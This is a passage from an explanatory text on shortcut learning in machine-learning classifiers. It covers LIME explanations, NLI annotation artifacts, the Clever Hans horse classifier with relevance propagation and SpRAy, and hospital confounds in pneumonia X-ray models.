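c(V) = the sum of I_j over all words j that appear in the explanation of at least one post in V

Each word counts only once, even if it appears in several of the chosen posts. Suppose the explanations of posts 1 and 2 each consist of "Posting" and "Host", the explanation of post 3 consists of "Bible" and "church", and all the weights are 1. "Posting" and "Host" then have an importance of √2, or about 1.41, and the other two words have an importance of 1. Post 1 alone has a coverage of 2.83. Adding post 3 raises the coverage by 2, while adding post 2 leaves it unchanged, so the procedure shows posts 1 and 3.

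Checking every possible set of posts would take too long in a large collection, so the procedure adds one post at a time, always the one that raises coverage most, until it reaches the number the reader is willing to look at. Coverage is "submodular", meaning that a post adds less coverage the more posts are already in the set. This guarantees that the chosen set has at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the highest possible coverage.

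### What crowd workers did with the explanations

Ribeiro and colleagues recruited people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, who knew the basics about religion but were not experts in machine learning. They saw explanations from the original and the cleaned classifier side by side for six posts, with up to six words in each explanation, and chose the classifier they thought would do better in the real world. The experiment had four versions with 100 people in each. The explanations came from either LIME or a simpler method that removes the most influential words until the output changes, and the posts were chosen either by submodular pick or at random.

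People were good at finding the better classifier in all four versions. They did much better with submodular pick than with random posts, and better with LIME than with the simpler method. The result is encouraging, but all 400 people judged the same pair of classifiers, which made the task fairly easy. The researchers had cleaned one classifier by removing words that made no sense as evidence, and they asked people which classifier used more sensible words. The choice would be harder if the misleading cue were a word that sounds relevant.

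In the other experiment, workers tried to repair the original classifier. Each saw ten posts with ten words in each explanation and marked the words the classifier should not use. Ten people did this in the first round, which produced ten retrained classifiers. Five new people then worked on each of these, which produced 50, and five more worked on each of the 50, which produced 250. Several rounds make sense because a retrained classifier can switch to new cues, as it did with names once the headers were gone.

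Average accuracy on the web pages rose, although the workers did not know those pages existed. It rose more with submodular pick than with random posts. Each round took 3.6 minutes on average, so a complete repair took about 11 minutes. A repair with submodular pick removed about 200 words. Workers largely agreed on what to remove. At least half of them had marked 174 of those words, and all of them had marked 68.

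### Equal scores on matched data, unequal scores elsewhere

For the newsgroups, choosing by accuracy on matched data meant choosing the worse classifier. Ribeiro and colleagues also simulated a case where that accuracy doesn't favour either classifier. The task was to tell positive from negative reviews, using 2,000 book reviews and, separately, 2,000 DVD reviews. They added ten artificial features to the data. Outside the test data, each feature appeared in 10% of the reviews of one class and 20% of the other. In the test data, each appeared in 10% of both classes, so it was no help in telling them apart.

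Each of these features is a weak cue, but together they are much stronger. If they occur independently and all favour the same class, a rule based only on whether a review has two or more of them classifies 68% of the training reviews correctly, but 50% of the test reviews.

Ribeiro and colleagues then trained pairs of random forests until they had two whose accuracy differed by no more than 0.1 percentage points on validation data and by at least 5 points on test data. Validation data are held-out examples used to choose between models, and here they came from the same source as the training data. There were 320 validation reviews, so the two forests must have got the same number right. On the 400 test reviews, one got at least 20 more right than the other. Some of that gap may be luck, since the researchers kept only pairs with a gap that large.

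A program stood in for a user. It marked as untrustworthy every artificial feature that appeared in the explanations, counted how many validation outputs depended on those features, and chose the forest with fewer such outputs. Over 800 runs, it found the better forest most often with LIME and submodular pick. The gap therefore can't have been entirely due to chance, but the program recognised every misleading feature immediately, which a real person might not do.

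Four years later, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues made the general argument in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020). A training procedure is *underspecified* if it can return many models with about the same accuracy on matched data. These models may behave very differently on other data.

One of D'Amour and colleagues' examples is natural language inference, in which a classifier reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise makes the hypothesis true (entailment), false (contradiction) or neither (neutral). They trained 100 copies of BERT, a language model from Google, on a collection called MultiNLI. The copies differed only in the random numbers used during training, and all scored between 83.4% and 84.4% on the matched test set.

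The researchers also ran the copies on HANS, a test set designed so that a particular shortcut fails. In MultiNLI, a hypothesis that shares many words with its premise is often entailed by it, but in HANS the overlap no longer predicts the label. Scores varied far more on HANS than on the matched test set. The rank correlation between the two was only 0.07, so the matched scores would have been almost no help in finding the copy that did best on HANS.

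D'Amour and colleagues distinguish this from structural failure, in which the spurious cue improves accuracy on matched data, so a model has to use it to get the best score. Retraining with different random numbers can help tell the two apart, because structural failure should affect all the copies in much the same way. Fixing the two problems also affects accuracy differently. When the researchers withheld the time stamps from a model that predicts kidney injury from hospital records, it did just as well on matched data. The cleaned newsgroups classifier lost 5.4 points, which suggests that its problem was largely structural. The simulated reviews have some of both problems, since the artificial features carry real information about the validation labels but the two forests relied on them to different degrees.

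### A classifier that never sees the premise

*What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* trains a classifier only on the metadata of news articles. This is a *signal-blind baseline*, a classifier that is not given the information the task needs. A baseline for the newsgroups might use only the headers, and one for chest X-rays might rank patients by hospital alone. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) built one for natural language inference by hiding the premise. Without the premise, nobody can tell whether it supports the hypothesis, so a classifier should do no better than always choosing the most common label.

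| Test set | Most common label | Hypothesis only |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 34.3% | 67.0% |
| MultiNLI, same genres as in training | 35.4% | 53.9% |
| MultiNLI, other genres | 35.2% | 52.3% |

The classifier simply counted words and pairs of words. It did so well because the crowd workers who wrote the hypotheses in these collections fell into habits. They read a premise and wrote one hypothesis for each label. To contradict a premise, they often added "nobody" or "no". For a neutral hypothesis, they added a purpose or a reason, which made it longer. For entailment, they replaced specific words with general ones such as "animal" and "outdoors". Both words appear in the example in SNLI's instructions, which may have started the habit.

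Text written by language models also contains recurring patterns. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) found that hypothesis-only classifiers score well on examples written by language models. Classifiers trained on these examples did much better on the output of other language models than on SNLI, so the models may share some patterns.

A high score from a classifier given only the hypothesis shows that the collection contains cues and that a model could score at least that well on matched data without doing the task, but not that any particular model does so. A model given both sentences might compare them properly, ignore the crowd workers' habits, and have the same accuracy as one that relies on them. A low score doesn't show that a collection is free of cues either. In MultiNLI, for example, the overlap between premise and hypothesis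 is a strong cue, but a classifier that isn't given the premise can't use it.

Gururangan and colleagues split each test set into "easy" examples, which the hypothesis-only classifier got right, and "hard" ones, which it got wrong, then tested three strong models of the time on both. The best, DIIN, scored 86.5% on SNLI overall, 93.4% on the easy examples and 72.7% on the hard ones. They concluded that such models rely heavily on the cues. *HypoNLI* (2020) likewise uses this gap to measure how far a model avoids them.

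The gap is weaker evidence than it seems. If DIIN had followed the same rule as the baseline, it would have misclassified every hard example, so it clearly used the premise as well. A model that did not use the cues might also do worse on the hard examples if they are more difficult for other reasons. For example, "animal" suggests entailment partly because a dog is an animal, and such examples are easy for a model that has learned what the words mean.

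Removing the easy examples from the training data is not a simple fix either, because deleting every contradiction that contains "no" makes "no" a cue for the other two labels. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) keeps the examples but gives less weight to those that are easy for a hypothesis-only model.

### From a cue in the data to a cue in the model

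A text collection can contain cues that a classifier trained on it doesn't use. *UNMASK* describes an automated procedure for finding such cues and testing whether a classifier depends on them. Its main experiment uses MultiNLI and two language models, BERT and RoBERTa, both small and old by the standards of 2026. Earlier work had established which cues each model exploits, so the results could be checked against those findings.

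To propose cues, GPT-4o reads 5,000 training examples without their labels, in batches of 40, and suggests up to five surface patterns per batch. It writes each pattern, such as "the hypothesis contains 'no', 'not' or 'never'", as a line of code that is true or false for a given example. Another language model, Qwen3-32B, checks that the code matches the description. For MultiNLI this produced 625 candidates, and removing faulty and duplicate patterns left 172. A pattern then has to predict a label in one part of the data and again in another. *UNMASK* ranks the patterns that pass by strength, frequency and precision, and keeps ten.

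**Screening.** Next, the procedure looks at examples in which the cue and the label disagree, such as a hypothesis that contains "not" but does not contradict its premise. If the model relies on the cue, it should wrongly answer "contradiction" more often here than on control examples without the cue. A two-proportion test checks whether the difference could be chance:

z = (r₁ − r₀) / √(r(1 − r)(1/n₁ + 1/n₀))

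r₁ and r₀ are the rates of "contradiction" answers with and without the cue, n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of examples, and r is the rate in both groups together. Suppose a model answers "contradiction" for 24 of 200 examples with the cue (12%) and 50 of 1,000 without it (5%). Then z is about 3.8, above the 2.33 needed for significance at the 1% level. All ten patterns passed on both models, so the screening removed none in this experiment. The screening also can't establish the cause, since sentences with "not" might be harder for other reasons.

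In the verification step, GPT-4o rewrites examples to remove the pattern without changing the correct label. The code checks that the pattern is gone, and Qwen3-32B labels the new version without seeing the original label, to check that the label is unchanged. If either check fails, GPT-4o tries again. The model under test counts as depending on the cue if its probability for the associated label falls by more than 3 percentage points on average and the fall is significant at the 1% level in a paired t-test.

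Nine of the ten patterns passed on BERT and six on RoBERTa. The table shows four of them. The odds ratio is the odds of the label when the pattern is present, divided by the odds when it is absent.

| Pattern | Associated label | Odds ratio | Average change on BERT | Text pairs | Verified on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences share more than two words | Entailment | 3.49 | −15.0 points | 106 | Both |
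| Negation in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 2.86 | −7.9 points | 421 | Both |
| "There", "is", "are" or "was" in the premise, "no" or "none" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 5.39 | −6.8 points | 78 | BERT only |
| "Always", "all" or "every" in the premise, "never", "none" or "no" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 10.01 | −7.4 points | 27 | Neither |

The last pattern has the highest odds ratio of the ten but failed on both models, which *UNMASK* takes as evidence that a strong correlation in the data does not guarantee that a model uses it. That is true in general, but this pattern is a poor example because the change on BERT was about as large as for ordinary negation, and a test with only 27 pairs had little chance of detecting it.

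Some of the rewrites may also have changed the correct label. A human reviewer checked 50 of the rewritten texts for this task and found that five no longer clearly had the original label, for instance because "never" had become "rarely". If one rewrite in ten changes the correct label, even a perfect classifier could show an average fall of up to 10 points. Four of the nine patterns verified on BERT showed a smaller fall than that. Changed labels probably don't explain the third pattern in the table, because RoBERTa's output hardly changed on the same rewritten texts. They are harder to rule out for patterns that affected both models' outputs.

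The difference between these two models may not hold for BERT and RoBERTa in general. The verdicts were the same in all three training runs of each model, but D'Amour and colleagues found that reliance on shortcuts also varies with the random numbers used in pretraining, the first phase, in which a language model learns from general text. They recommend treating such results as applying only to the particular trained model.

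Knowing the cues helped reduce their influence. The best remedy, which gives less weight to examples that a model can solve from the cues alone, raised BERT's accuracy on HANS from 52.4% to 65.0% and lowered its accuracy on the matched MultiNLI test by at most 1.2 points. RoBERTa started at 74.5% on HANS and gained 4.1 points.

*UNMASK* also includes a check on film reviews, where the proposed patterns were words such as "excellent" and "stupid". These words predict the label because they express the opinion that the classifier is supposed to detect. None of the 13 patterns with enough examples to test passed verification, presumably because each rewritten review had to express the same opinion in other words. But when the task was to detect toxic comments, the pattern with the largest effect was insults such as "idiot" and "stupid". Removing them lowered BERT's probability of "toxic" by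 66.8 points. Most people would count an insult as good evidence of toxicity, so a person still has to decide which verified patterns are spurious.

Some cues never reach that stage, because the procedure can only find patterns that fit into a line of code. A single word like "Posting" would be easy to express that way, but a prolific poster's topics and writing style would not.

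## A horse classifier that read a copyright tag

In the early 1900s a retired Berlin schoolteacher, Wilhelm von Osten, exhibited a horse called Clever Hans that seemed to do arithmetic, usually tapping out the right answer with a hoof. In 1904 a commission led by the psychologist Carl Stumpf looked for trickery and found none, partly because Hans also gave strangers the right answers. Stumpf's student Oskar Pfungst then ran controlled tests, which he published in 1907. Hans nearly always got the answer wrong when the questioner did not know it, and he also failed when blinders kept him from seeing the questioner. Pfungst worked out that people unknowingly leaned forward slightly after asking a question, which started the tapping, and raised their heads a little when the count reached the right number, which stopped it. When Pfungst made the same movements on purpose, he could get Hans to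 tap any number.

Testing Hans with strangers was a poor check because they also knew the answers and so gave the same signals. Pfungst revealed the horse's reliance on these signals by removing them, and then by giving them without asking a real question. Researchers now call a classifier a "Clever Hans" if it gets its right answers from a spurious cue. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) describes the best-known example, which is a horse classifier.

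### Two classifiers with the same score for horses

The photos came from PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 pictures long used to compare image classifiers. Its labels record which of 20 kinds of object each picture contains. Lapuschkin and colleagues compared a Fisher vector classifier with a neural network. The Fisher vector classifier, an older type, describes the edges in many small patches of a photo, summarises how these patches differ from typical ones, and feeds the summary to a linear classifier. The neural network was trained first on ImageNet, a much larger photo collection, and then on PASCAL VOC photos.

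The usual score on this benchmark is average precision. For the class "horse", the classifier gives each test photo a horse score, and the photos are ranked from highest to lowest. For each photo that contains a horse, precision is the share of photos ranked at or above it that contain a horse. Average precision is the mean of these values, and it is 100% if every horse photo ranks above all the others.

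| Class | Fisher vector | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Horse | 80.45% | 81.60% |
| Cat | 59.92% | 81.10% |
| Sheep | 49.58% | 74.04% |
| Cow | 47.60% | 61.10% |
| Bird | 45.90% | 80.77% |
| Dog | 42.28% | 76.17% |
| Average of all 20 classes | 59.99% | 72.12% |

Someone comparing the two columns would worry about birds and dogs but would probably think the horses were fine. The first column alone gives more reason to suspect the horse result, because it is odd for a classifier to do so well on horses when it does so badly on cows and dogs. But the horse photos could just be easier to classify, since many of them show riders at jumping competitions and look much alike.

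Attribution maps showed that the most relevant parts of a horse photo were the horse and rider for the network, but often the lower left corner for the Fisher vector classifier. That corner contained a source tag, a small line of text with the picture's copyright notice. About a fifth of the horse photos in both the training and test sets had such a tag, and all the tagged photos came from the same horse-themed website. People had used the benchmark for almost a decade without noticing the tags.

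Lapuschkin and colleagues then removed the tag from a horse photo. The Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse, while the network's output hardly changed. When they pasted the tag onto a photo of a sports car on a green meadow, the Fisher vector classifier's output switched from "car" to "horse".

A few edited photos can't show how often this happens, and the classifier may already have scored a car on a meadow fairly close to "horse". But the results on the whole test set fit the same explanation. The Fisher vector classifier found a considerably larger share of the horses in tagged photos than in untagged ones, while the tag made little difference to the network.

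The tag was a shortcut that was just as useful on the matched test set, so the classifier had not overfitted in the strict sense, though the paper says it "overfitted" the dataset. If about one photo in twenty shows a horse, ranking the tagged photos first and the rest at random would give an average precision of less than 30%. Most of the classifier's 80.45% must therefore have come from other features, including horses, riders and the hurdles they jump over.

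The network may have ignored the tag because it already had features for recognising horses. Lapuschkin and colleagues point out that ImageNet has classes such as "zebra" and "sorrel" (a reddish-brown horse). The Fisher vector classifier learned only from the small PASCAL VOC collection. It also computes separate summaries for different areas of the photo, which makes it easy to learn a rule about one corner. The two models trained on different editions of PASCAL VOC, the network on the 2012 edition, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the model type.

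### How relevance propagation makes a map

The maps came from *layer-wise relevance propagation* (LRP). A neural network computes its output in layers of simple units called neurons, each of which combines values from the layer below. LRP starts with the output score and works backwards, dividing the score among the neurons of each layer until every pixel has a share. The basic rule is

R_i = Σ_j (z_ij / Σ_k z_kj) · R_j

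R_j is the relevance of neuron j, and z_ij is what neuron i in the layer below contributed to it, usually neuron i's activation times the weight of the connection. The sum over k covers everything that contributed to neuron j. Each neuron's relevance is divided among its inputs in proportion to their contributions. The total stays the same from layer to layer, so the pixel scores add up to the output.

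For example, suppose the "horse" score is 6, with 4 from neuron A and 2 from neuron B. Pixel 1 contributed 3 to A and pixel 2 contributed 1. Pixel 2 also contributed 1 to B, and pixel 3 contributed 3 to B. Pixel 1 then gets three quarters of A's relevance, which is 3. Pixel 2 gets a quarter of A's and a quarter of B's, which add up to 1.5. Pixel 3 gets three quarters of B's, which is 1.5. The three pixel scores add up to the original 6.

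The basic rule becomes unstable when contributions nearly cancel. If a neuron receives +5 and −4.9, the sum is 0.1, and the two inputs get 50 times and −49 times the neuron's relevance. Practical variants add a small number to the denominator or handle positive and negative contributions separately. Lapuschkin and colleagues used different variants for their two classifiers. For the Fisher vector classifier, they also had to spread each patch's relevance evenly over its pixels, so its maps are blurrier than the network's.

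LRP needs the model's weights and intermediate values, so it is not strictly a black-box method. Someone who can use a classifier only through a website could run LIME, which just queries the classifier, or paste a tag onto a photo of a car, but could not run LRP. With full access, LRP takes much less computation than LIME because it needs one backward pass per photo instead of a thousand queries. It also doesn't alter the photo, so nobody has to choose what to put in place of a covered segment. But this also means it doesn't test what would happen if the corner looked different, so the edited photos were still necessary.

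Because the scores add up, regions are easy to compare. PASCAL VOC includes a box around each object, and Lapuschkin and colleagues divided the average relevance of pixels outside the box by the average inside it, counting only pixels with positive relevance. The Fisher vector classifier generally had a higher ratio than the network, especially for boats, where it relied on water in the lower part of the picture. Given a photo of a shipwreck on land, the Fisher vector classifier output "aeroplane", while in the network the outline of the wreck still counted as evidence for "boat". A high ratio alone does not prove a shortcut, since the network also had fairly high ratios for chairs, sofas and dining tables, which often appear in the same room.

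### Sorting the maps into strategies

Somebody had to look at the right maps to find the tag, and four out of five horse photos don't have one. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore developed *spectral relevance analysis* (SpRAy), which groups the maps so that a person only needs to look at a few from each group. It works as follows:

1. SpRAy computes an LRP map for every photo of a class.
2. It shrinks the maps to the same small size. The researchers used 20 by 20 squares, and found much the same groups with anything from 5 by 5 to 50 by 50.
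3. It links each map to the maps most similar to it, which turns the collection into a network of links, and looks for clusters in that network.
4. It estimates how many clusters there are and how well they separate.
5. A person looks at examples from each cluster and decides what they have in common. A two-dimensional plot that puts similar maps close together can help with this.

The third and fourth steps use a method called spectral clustering. Let W be a table with a 1 for each pair of linked maps and a 0 for each other pair, and let D be a diagonal table with each map's number of links. The method computes the eigenvalues of L = D − W, which are numbers that describe how well connected the collection is. The number of eigenvalues equal to zero is the number of completely separate groups. Four maps linked in two separate pairs, for instance, have the eigenvalues 0, 0, 2 and 2. A single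 link between the pairs changes them to 0, 0.59, 2 and 3.41. Real groups nearly always have a few links between them, so one looks for several eigenvalues close to zero followed by a clear jump. (The researchers used a normalised version of L, which allows comparisons between classes of different sizes.)

For the Fisher vector classifier, "horse" was the class with the strongest sign of separate groups. SpRAy found four strategies:

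- a horse and rider
- a source tag in portrait-format photos
- hurdles and other surroundings typical of riding
- a source tag in landscape-format photos

Two of the four groups share the same cue, the copyright tag. SpRAy compares where the relevance falls, not what is there, and the tag probably ends up in different places once the maps have the same shape. A person has to recognise that both groups are about the tag, and that a tag, unlike a horse, is a bad reason to answer "horse". When the researchers clustered the photos themselves, or the network's maps, no group formed around the tag.

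The researchers already knew about the tag, so finding it again mainly showed that SpRAy could work. More impressively, SpRAy found a shortcut in the neural network that they had missed when they looked through its maps by hand. The shortcut involved aeroplanes, the network's second-best class, with an average precision of 88.08%. The network needs square inputs, so the researchers had filled the space above and below landscape photos by copying the edge pixels. For a plane in the sky, this produces plain blue strips, and SpRAy found a group of photos in which these strips had high relevance.

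To check this, the researchers filled the space in other ways. Random noise lowered the "aeroplane" score the most. In photos without aeroplanes, plain sky-blue strips raised the score, more at the top and bottom than at the sides. The network relied mostly on the planes themselves, so the strips were only a partial shortcut. The researchers had added the strips while preparing the data, so checking the original photos for suspicious features would not have found them.

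### A harder test for SpRAy

The source tag was easy for SpRAy to find because it was either present or absent, was usually near the same corner, and appeared in a fifth of the horse photos. In April 2026, Delzer and Bender published a test of SpRAy under harder conditions. They were interested in it because most methods for correcting a shortcut need a label for the group each example belongs to, such as smiling faces with a faint watermark, and people rarely have those labels.

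They trained neural networks on nine datasets made from five image collections. Each dataset had two classes and one known cue. Eight had 1,000 images each, 800 for training and 200 for validation. In the symmetric versions, the cue matched the class in 98% of the images, which left two rare groups with eight training images and two validation images each. The asymmetric versions had one rare group of that size. The ninth dataset, of ovarian follicles under a microscope, kept its natural correlation between follicle size and growth stage.

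The networks learned the shortcuts. In the simplest collection, the network had to tell whether a small red square was dark or bright, and the shortcut was the brightness of the background. The network trained on the symmetric version got 97.5% of the validation images right, but only 51.1% of a test set with equal numbers from all four groups. Its accuracy in the worst group was 1.8%.

SpRAy recovered the rare groups with mixed success. For each rare group, the last column gives the share of images SpRAy assigned to it that belonged there.

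| Images | Cue | Correct in the rare groups |
|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | Background brightness | 100% and 82% |
| Squares, asymmetric | Background brightness | 100% |
| Smiling faces, symmetric | Strength of a watermark | 20% and 58% |
| Tissue slides, asymmetric | Colouring from the hospital | 82% |
| Follicles | Size of the follicle | 76% and 63% |

SpRAy did not produce usable labels for both classes in the other four datasets, which were the asymmetric smiling faces, the symmetric tissue slides, and both versions of a task in which the network had to recognise blond hair and the cue was gender. The result for the smiling faces is surprising because SpRAy's original success was detecting a watermark. Here, SpRAy put 30 unsmiling faces in the group with a strong watermark, but only six belonged there. Delzer and Bender suggest this happened because every face had a watermark,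 which varied continuously from faint to strong, and because the rare groups may have been too small and varied to form a recognisable pattern.

SpRAy also found groups that nobody had planned. It sorted some tissue slides by a black bar across the image, and some of the blond-hair photos by background colour. Delzer and Bender wanted labels for a particular cue, so these groups were a distraction. The groups might have been useful to someone looking for unknown shortcuts, but Delzer and Bender had no labels for the bar or the background colour, so they could not check how much the networks depended on either.

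The figures in the table probably flatter SpRAy. Automatic clustering almost never gave usable labels, so Delzer and Bender drew the groups by hand on two-dimensional plots, after trying many settings. They knew which cue they were looking for, and they doubt that someone who did not would have found the same groups. (Other researchers have tested explanation methods on people who did not know the cue.)

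### Choosing a model with two examples per group

Even with correct group labels, Delzer and Bender had trouble telling whether a correction had worked. They used the validation data to choose each correction method's settings, such as which layer of the network to change. For methods that use group labels, they kept the model with the highest average of the four group accuracies.

With two validation images in a rare group, accuracy in that group can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, and a single image changes the average across groups by 12.5 percentage points. Suppose a corrected model is right about half of the time in both rare groups of a symmetric dataset. It has a 1 in 16 chance of getting all four rare validation images right. If 100 settings all produce models like this, with independent errors, about six will look perfect on the rare groups. A larger search therefore makes it more likely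 that the winning model was just lucky.

Something like this seems to have happened with P-ClArC, a method that removes the cue from the network's internal representation of an image. On the asymmetric blond-hair photos, changing the first layer gave the highest validation score, but changing the sixth gave the highest test score. Wrong group labels add to the problem, because one of the two validation images may not belong to the group. On the symmetric smiling faces, a related method called RR-ClArC reached 68.7% on the test set with the true labels and 57.0% with SpRAy's. The correction could still work with SpRAy's labels, since another of the 20 models with the highest validation scores did about as well on the test set as the best one trained with true labels, but there was no reason in the validation data to choose it.

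Counterfactual knowledge distillation, which doesn't need group labels, had the best average group accuracy on six of the nine datasets. It changes an image until the network's predicted class flips, and a teacher judges whether the image now belongs to the other class. If it doesn't, the method adds the changed image to the training data with its old label, which provides examples where the cue fails. This raised test accuracy from 51.1% to 94.5% on the symmetric squares but made no difference on the asymmetric tissue slides. The comparison may somewhat favour this method, because the teacher was a second network trained on balanced data instead of a human expert, and because Bender helped invent the method.

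### Models trained without labels

The Fisher vector classifier learned to use the tag because the tag helped it predict the label "horse". *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (2024) used explanation techniques based on LRP to examine models trained without labels, and found that they too are often right for the wrong reasons. This matters because developers often train a small classifier on the internal representation of a large model of this kind, using far fewer labelled examples.

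*The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (2020) had already found this in anomaly detectors, which flag inputs that look unusual. The study compared the parts of each image that a detector relied on with annotations of where the anomaly was. Every detector it tested was sometimes right for the wrong reason, and their faults differed. Combining several detectors reduced the problem, which makes sense when their faults differ. It would help less if they all relied on the same thing, as horse classifiers trained on the same tagged photos might.

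A model can learn a shortcut without labels, because training without labels still gives it a task. Suppose a model learns by matching different crops of the same tissue slide. The hospital's colouring is the same in every crop, so it is useful for matching, and the model's representation may end up recording colour more clearly than cell shape. A cancer classifier then trained on this representation could rely on colour, especially if there are few labelled slides and colour happens to correlate with cancer in them. Every other classifier built on the same model would start with the same weakness.

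Better labelled data might not be enough to fix this. One method Delzer and Bender tested retrains only a network's last layer, on equal numbers of examples from each group. It assumes that the earlier layers already extract the right features. If those layers have largely discarded information about the shape of the cells, retraining the last layer cannot recover it.

Starting from an existing model can also help a classifier avoid some shortcuts in the new data, as it probably did for the network that ignored the copyright tag. But the classifier may inherit other shortcuts from the old data. An intervention test on the finished classifier can detect both kinds, because the tester doesn't need to know which stage of training introduced the cue.

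## Pneumonia classifiers and the hospital an X-ray came from

Lapuschkin and colleagues could test the horse classifier by cutting the copyright tag out of a photo. Chest X-rays can contain a cue that can't be removed this way, because traces of the hospital where the X-ray was taken are spread across nearly the whole image. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) investigated this in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, using 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems.

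| | NIH Clinical Center | Mount Sinai | Indiana University network |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-rays | 112,120 | 42,396 | 3,807 |
| Labelled as pneumonia | 1,353 (1.2%) | 14,515 (34.2%) | 39 (1.0%) |
| Average age | 46.9 | 63.2 | 49.6 |
| Who or what made the labels | Program with handwritten rules | Program trained on 405 reports | Human curators |

All the labels came from radiologists' written reports. The researchers attributed Mount Sinai's high rate partly to looser labelling and partly to its patients, since most of its X-rays were portable scans of inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department.

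They trained the same kind of neural network on images from NIH, from Mount Sinai, and from both. They then tested each network on new patients from those two hospitals and on all the Indiana images, which they had kept out of training. The table shows the AUCs.

| Training data | NIH | Mount Sinai | NIH and Mount Sinai pooled | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
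| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The network trained on both hospitals scored 0.931 on its matched test set and 0.815 in Indiana. Overfitting in the strict sense can't explain the gap, because the matched test set contained new patients. Poor generalisation to a new hospital doesn't seem to explain it either. The 0.931 is the unusual score, because the same network scored only 0.733 within NIH and 0.805 within Mount Sinai. It did at least as well in Indiana as in either hospital it trained on, and it had the highest Indiana score of the three networks.

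### How a pooled score can exceed both of its parts

The AUC is based on comparing pairs of X-rays, one with pneumonia and one without. In a pooled test set, the two often come from different hospitals, and a network can then rank them correctly just by recognising the hospitals.

To see how far this goes, suppose we rank every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image and treat images from the same hospital as ties. Let p be Mount Sinai's share of the pneumonia cases and q its share of the other X-rays. The published counts give

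p = 14,515 / (14,515 + 1,353) = 0.915

q = 27,881 / (27,881 + 110,767) = 0.201

The order is right if the pneumonia case is from Mount Sinai and the other X-ray is from NIH, which has probability p(1 − q). Ties count as half. The AUC is therefore

p(1 − q) + ½[pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)] = ½ + ½(p − q) = 0.857

Zech and colleagues added a baseline of this kind after outside reviewers had seen their analysis. They report a score of 0.861 on their test set, which has a slightly different mix of patients. Like the text classifier that never sees the premise, this ranking ignores all the relevant evidence, yet it scores higher than the pooled network does within either hospital.

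The same counts show what the pooled AUC mostly measures:

| Pneumonia case from | Other X-ray from | Share of all pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Mount Sinai | NIH | 73.1% |
| Mount Sinai | Mount Sinai | 18.4% |
| NIH | NIH | 6.8% |
| NIH | Mount Sinai | 1.7% |

Only about a quarter of the pairs consist of two patients from the same hospital. A network that always ranked Mount Sinai patients above NIH patients, and ranked patients within each hospital exactly as well as the pooled network did, would score 0.731 × 1 + 0.184 × 0.805 + 0.068 × 0.733 + 0.017 × 0, or about 0.929, compared with the published figure of 0.931.

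This match doesn't prove that the network worked that way, because Mount Sinai's pneumonia patients may look much sicker than NIH's other patients. The network trained only on Mount Sinai images could not have learned that NIH images are rarely positive, yet its scores imply that it ordered about 89% of the mixed pairs correctly. For the network trained only on NIH images, the figure is about 79%. Training on both hospitals raised the figure to about 98% but hardly changed the scores within each hospital, as one would expect if the network had mainly learned to tell the hospitals apart.

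The inflated score would matter in practice because a doctor who works in one hospital would see much worse results than the pooled ones. The researchers set a threshold for each test set so that the network detected 95% of the pneumonia cases. It then correctly ruled out pneumonia in 70.6% of the patients without it in the pooled test set, but in only 23.4% at NIH, 45.1% at Mount Sinai and 23.0% in Indiana.

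### A cue in most of the picture

A network that relies on which hospital an X-ray came from has to recognise the hospital from the image. Zech and colleagues trained a separate network solely to identify the hospital, and it was correct for 99.95% of the NIH test images, 99.98% of those from Mount Sinai and 95.6% of those from Indiana.

They then made activation maps, a type of attribution map, to see where in the picture the evidence was. Near its end, the network divides an X-ray into a grid of 7 by 7 regions. Each region gets a score Y for each hospital, which is a weighted sum of the features the network found there. The scores convert into a probability for the region:

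P(NIH) = e^Y(NIH) / (e^Y(NIH) + e^Y(Mount Sinai) + e^Y(Indiana))

In 100 NIH images, an average of 35.7 of the 49 regions were each enough on their own for the classifier to give NIH a probability of at least 95% as the source. No image had fewer than 21 such regions. The corners contributed most, and in some images the map highlighted a metal token that technicians place next to the patient to mark left and right.

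The token would be easy to cover, but the rest would not. Regions this deep in a network also draw on the surrounding parts of the picture, so the map exaggerates how much each one reveals by itself. In *When More is Less*, Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023) avoided this problem by giving networks only a small square from the centre of each X-ray, using four public collections from NIH, Boston, Stanford and Spain. With a square of 8 by 8 pixels, a network could tell the Boston and Stanford images from the other two collections 99.6% of the time, and it identified the right collection out of the four 73% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. In *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, Rafferty and Rajan (2025) could still tell such collections apart with near-perfect accuracy.

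The activation maps are for the network that detects hospitals, so they show that the cue is available and easy to learn, but not that the pneumonia network used it. Compton and colleagues came closer to testing this by examining networks trained to detect disease. A linear classifier could identify the hospital almost perfectly from such a network's internal representation of an X-ray, even for hospitals the network had never seen in training. But a network can represent the hospital without using it to detect disease.

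### Dividing the same amount of pneumonia in five ways

Since Zech and colleagues could not remove the cue from the images, they changed how well it predicted pneumonia. They built five cohorts, each with 10,000 patients from NIH and 10,000 from Mount Sinai. Every cohort had an overall pneumonia rate of 5%, with equal rates for men and women, but the cohorts differed in how the pneumonia cases were divided between the hospitals. The researchers trained a network on each cohort, then tested it on new patients, with cases divided the same way, and on the Indiana images.

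| Cohort | Rate at NIH | Rate at Mount Sinai | AUC from hospital alone | AUC on matched test set | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH severe | 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.758 | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| NIH mild | 9% | 1% | 0.711 | 0.807 | 0.703 |
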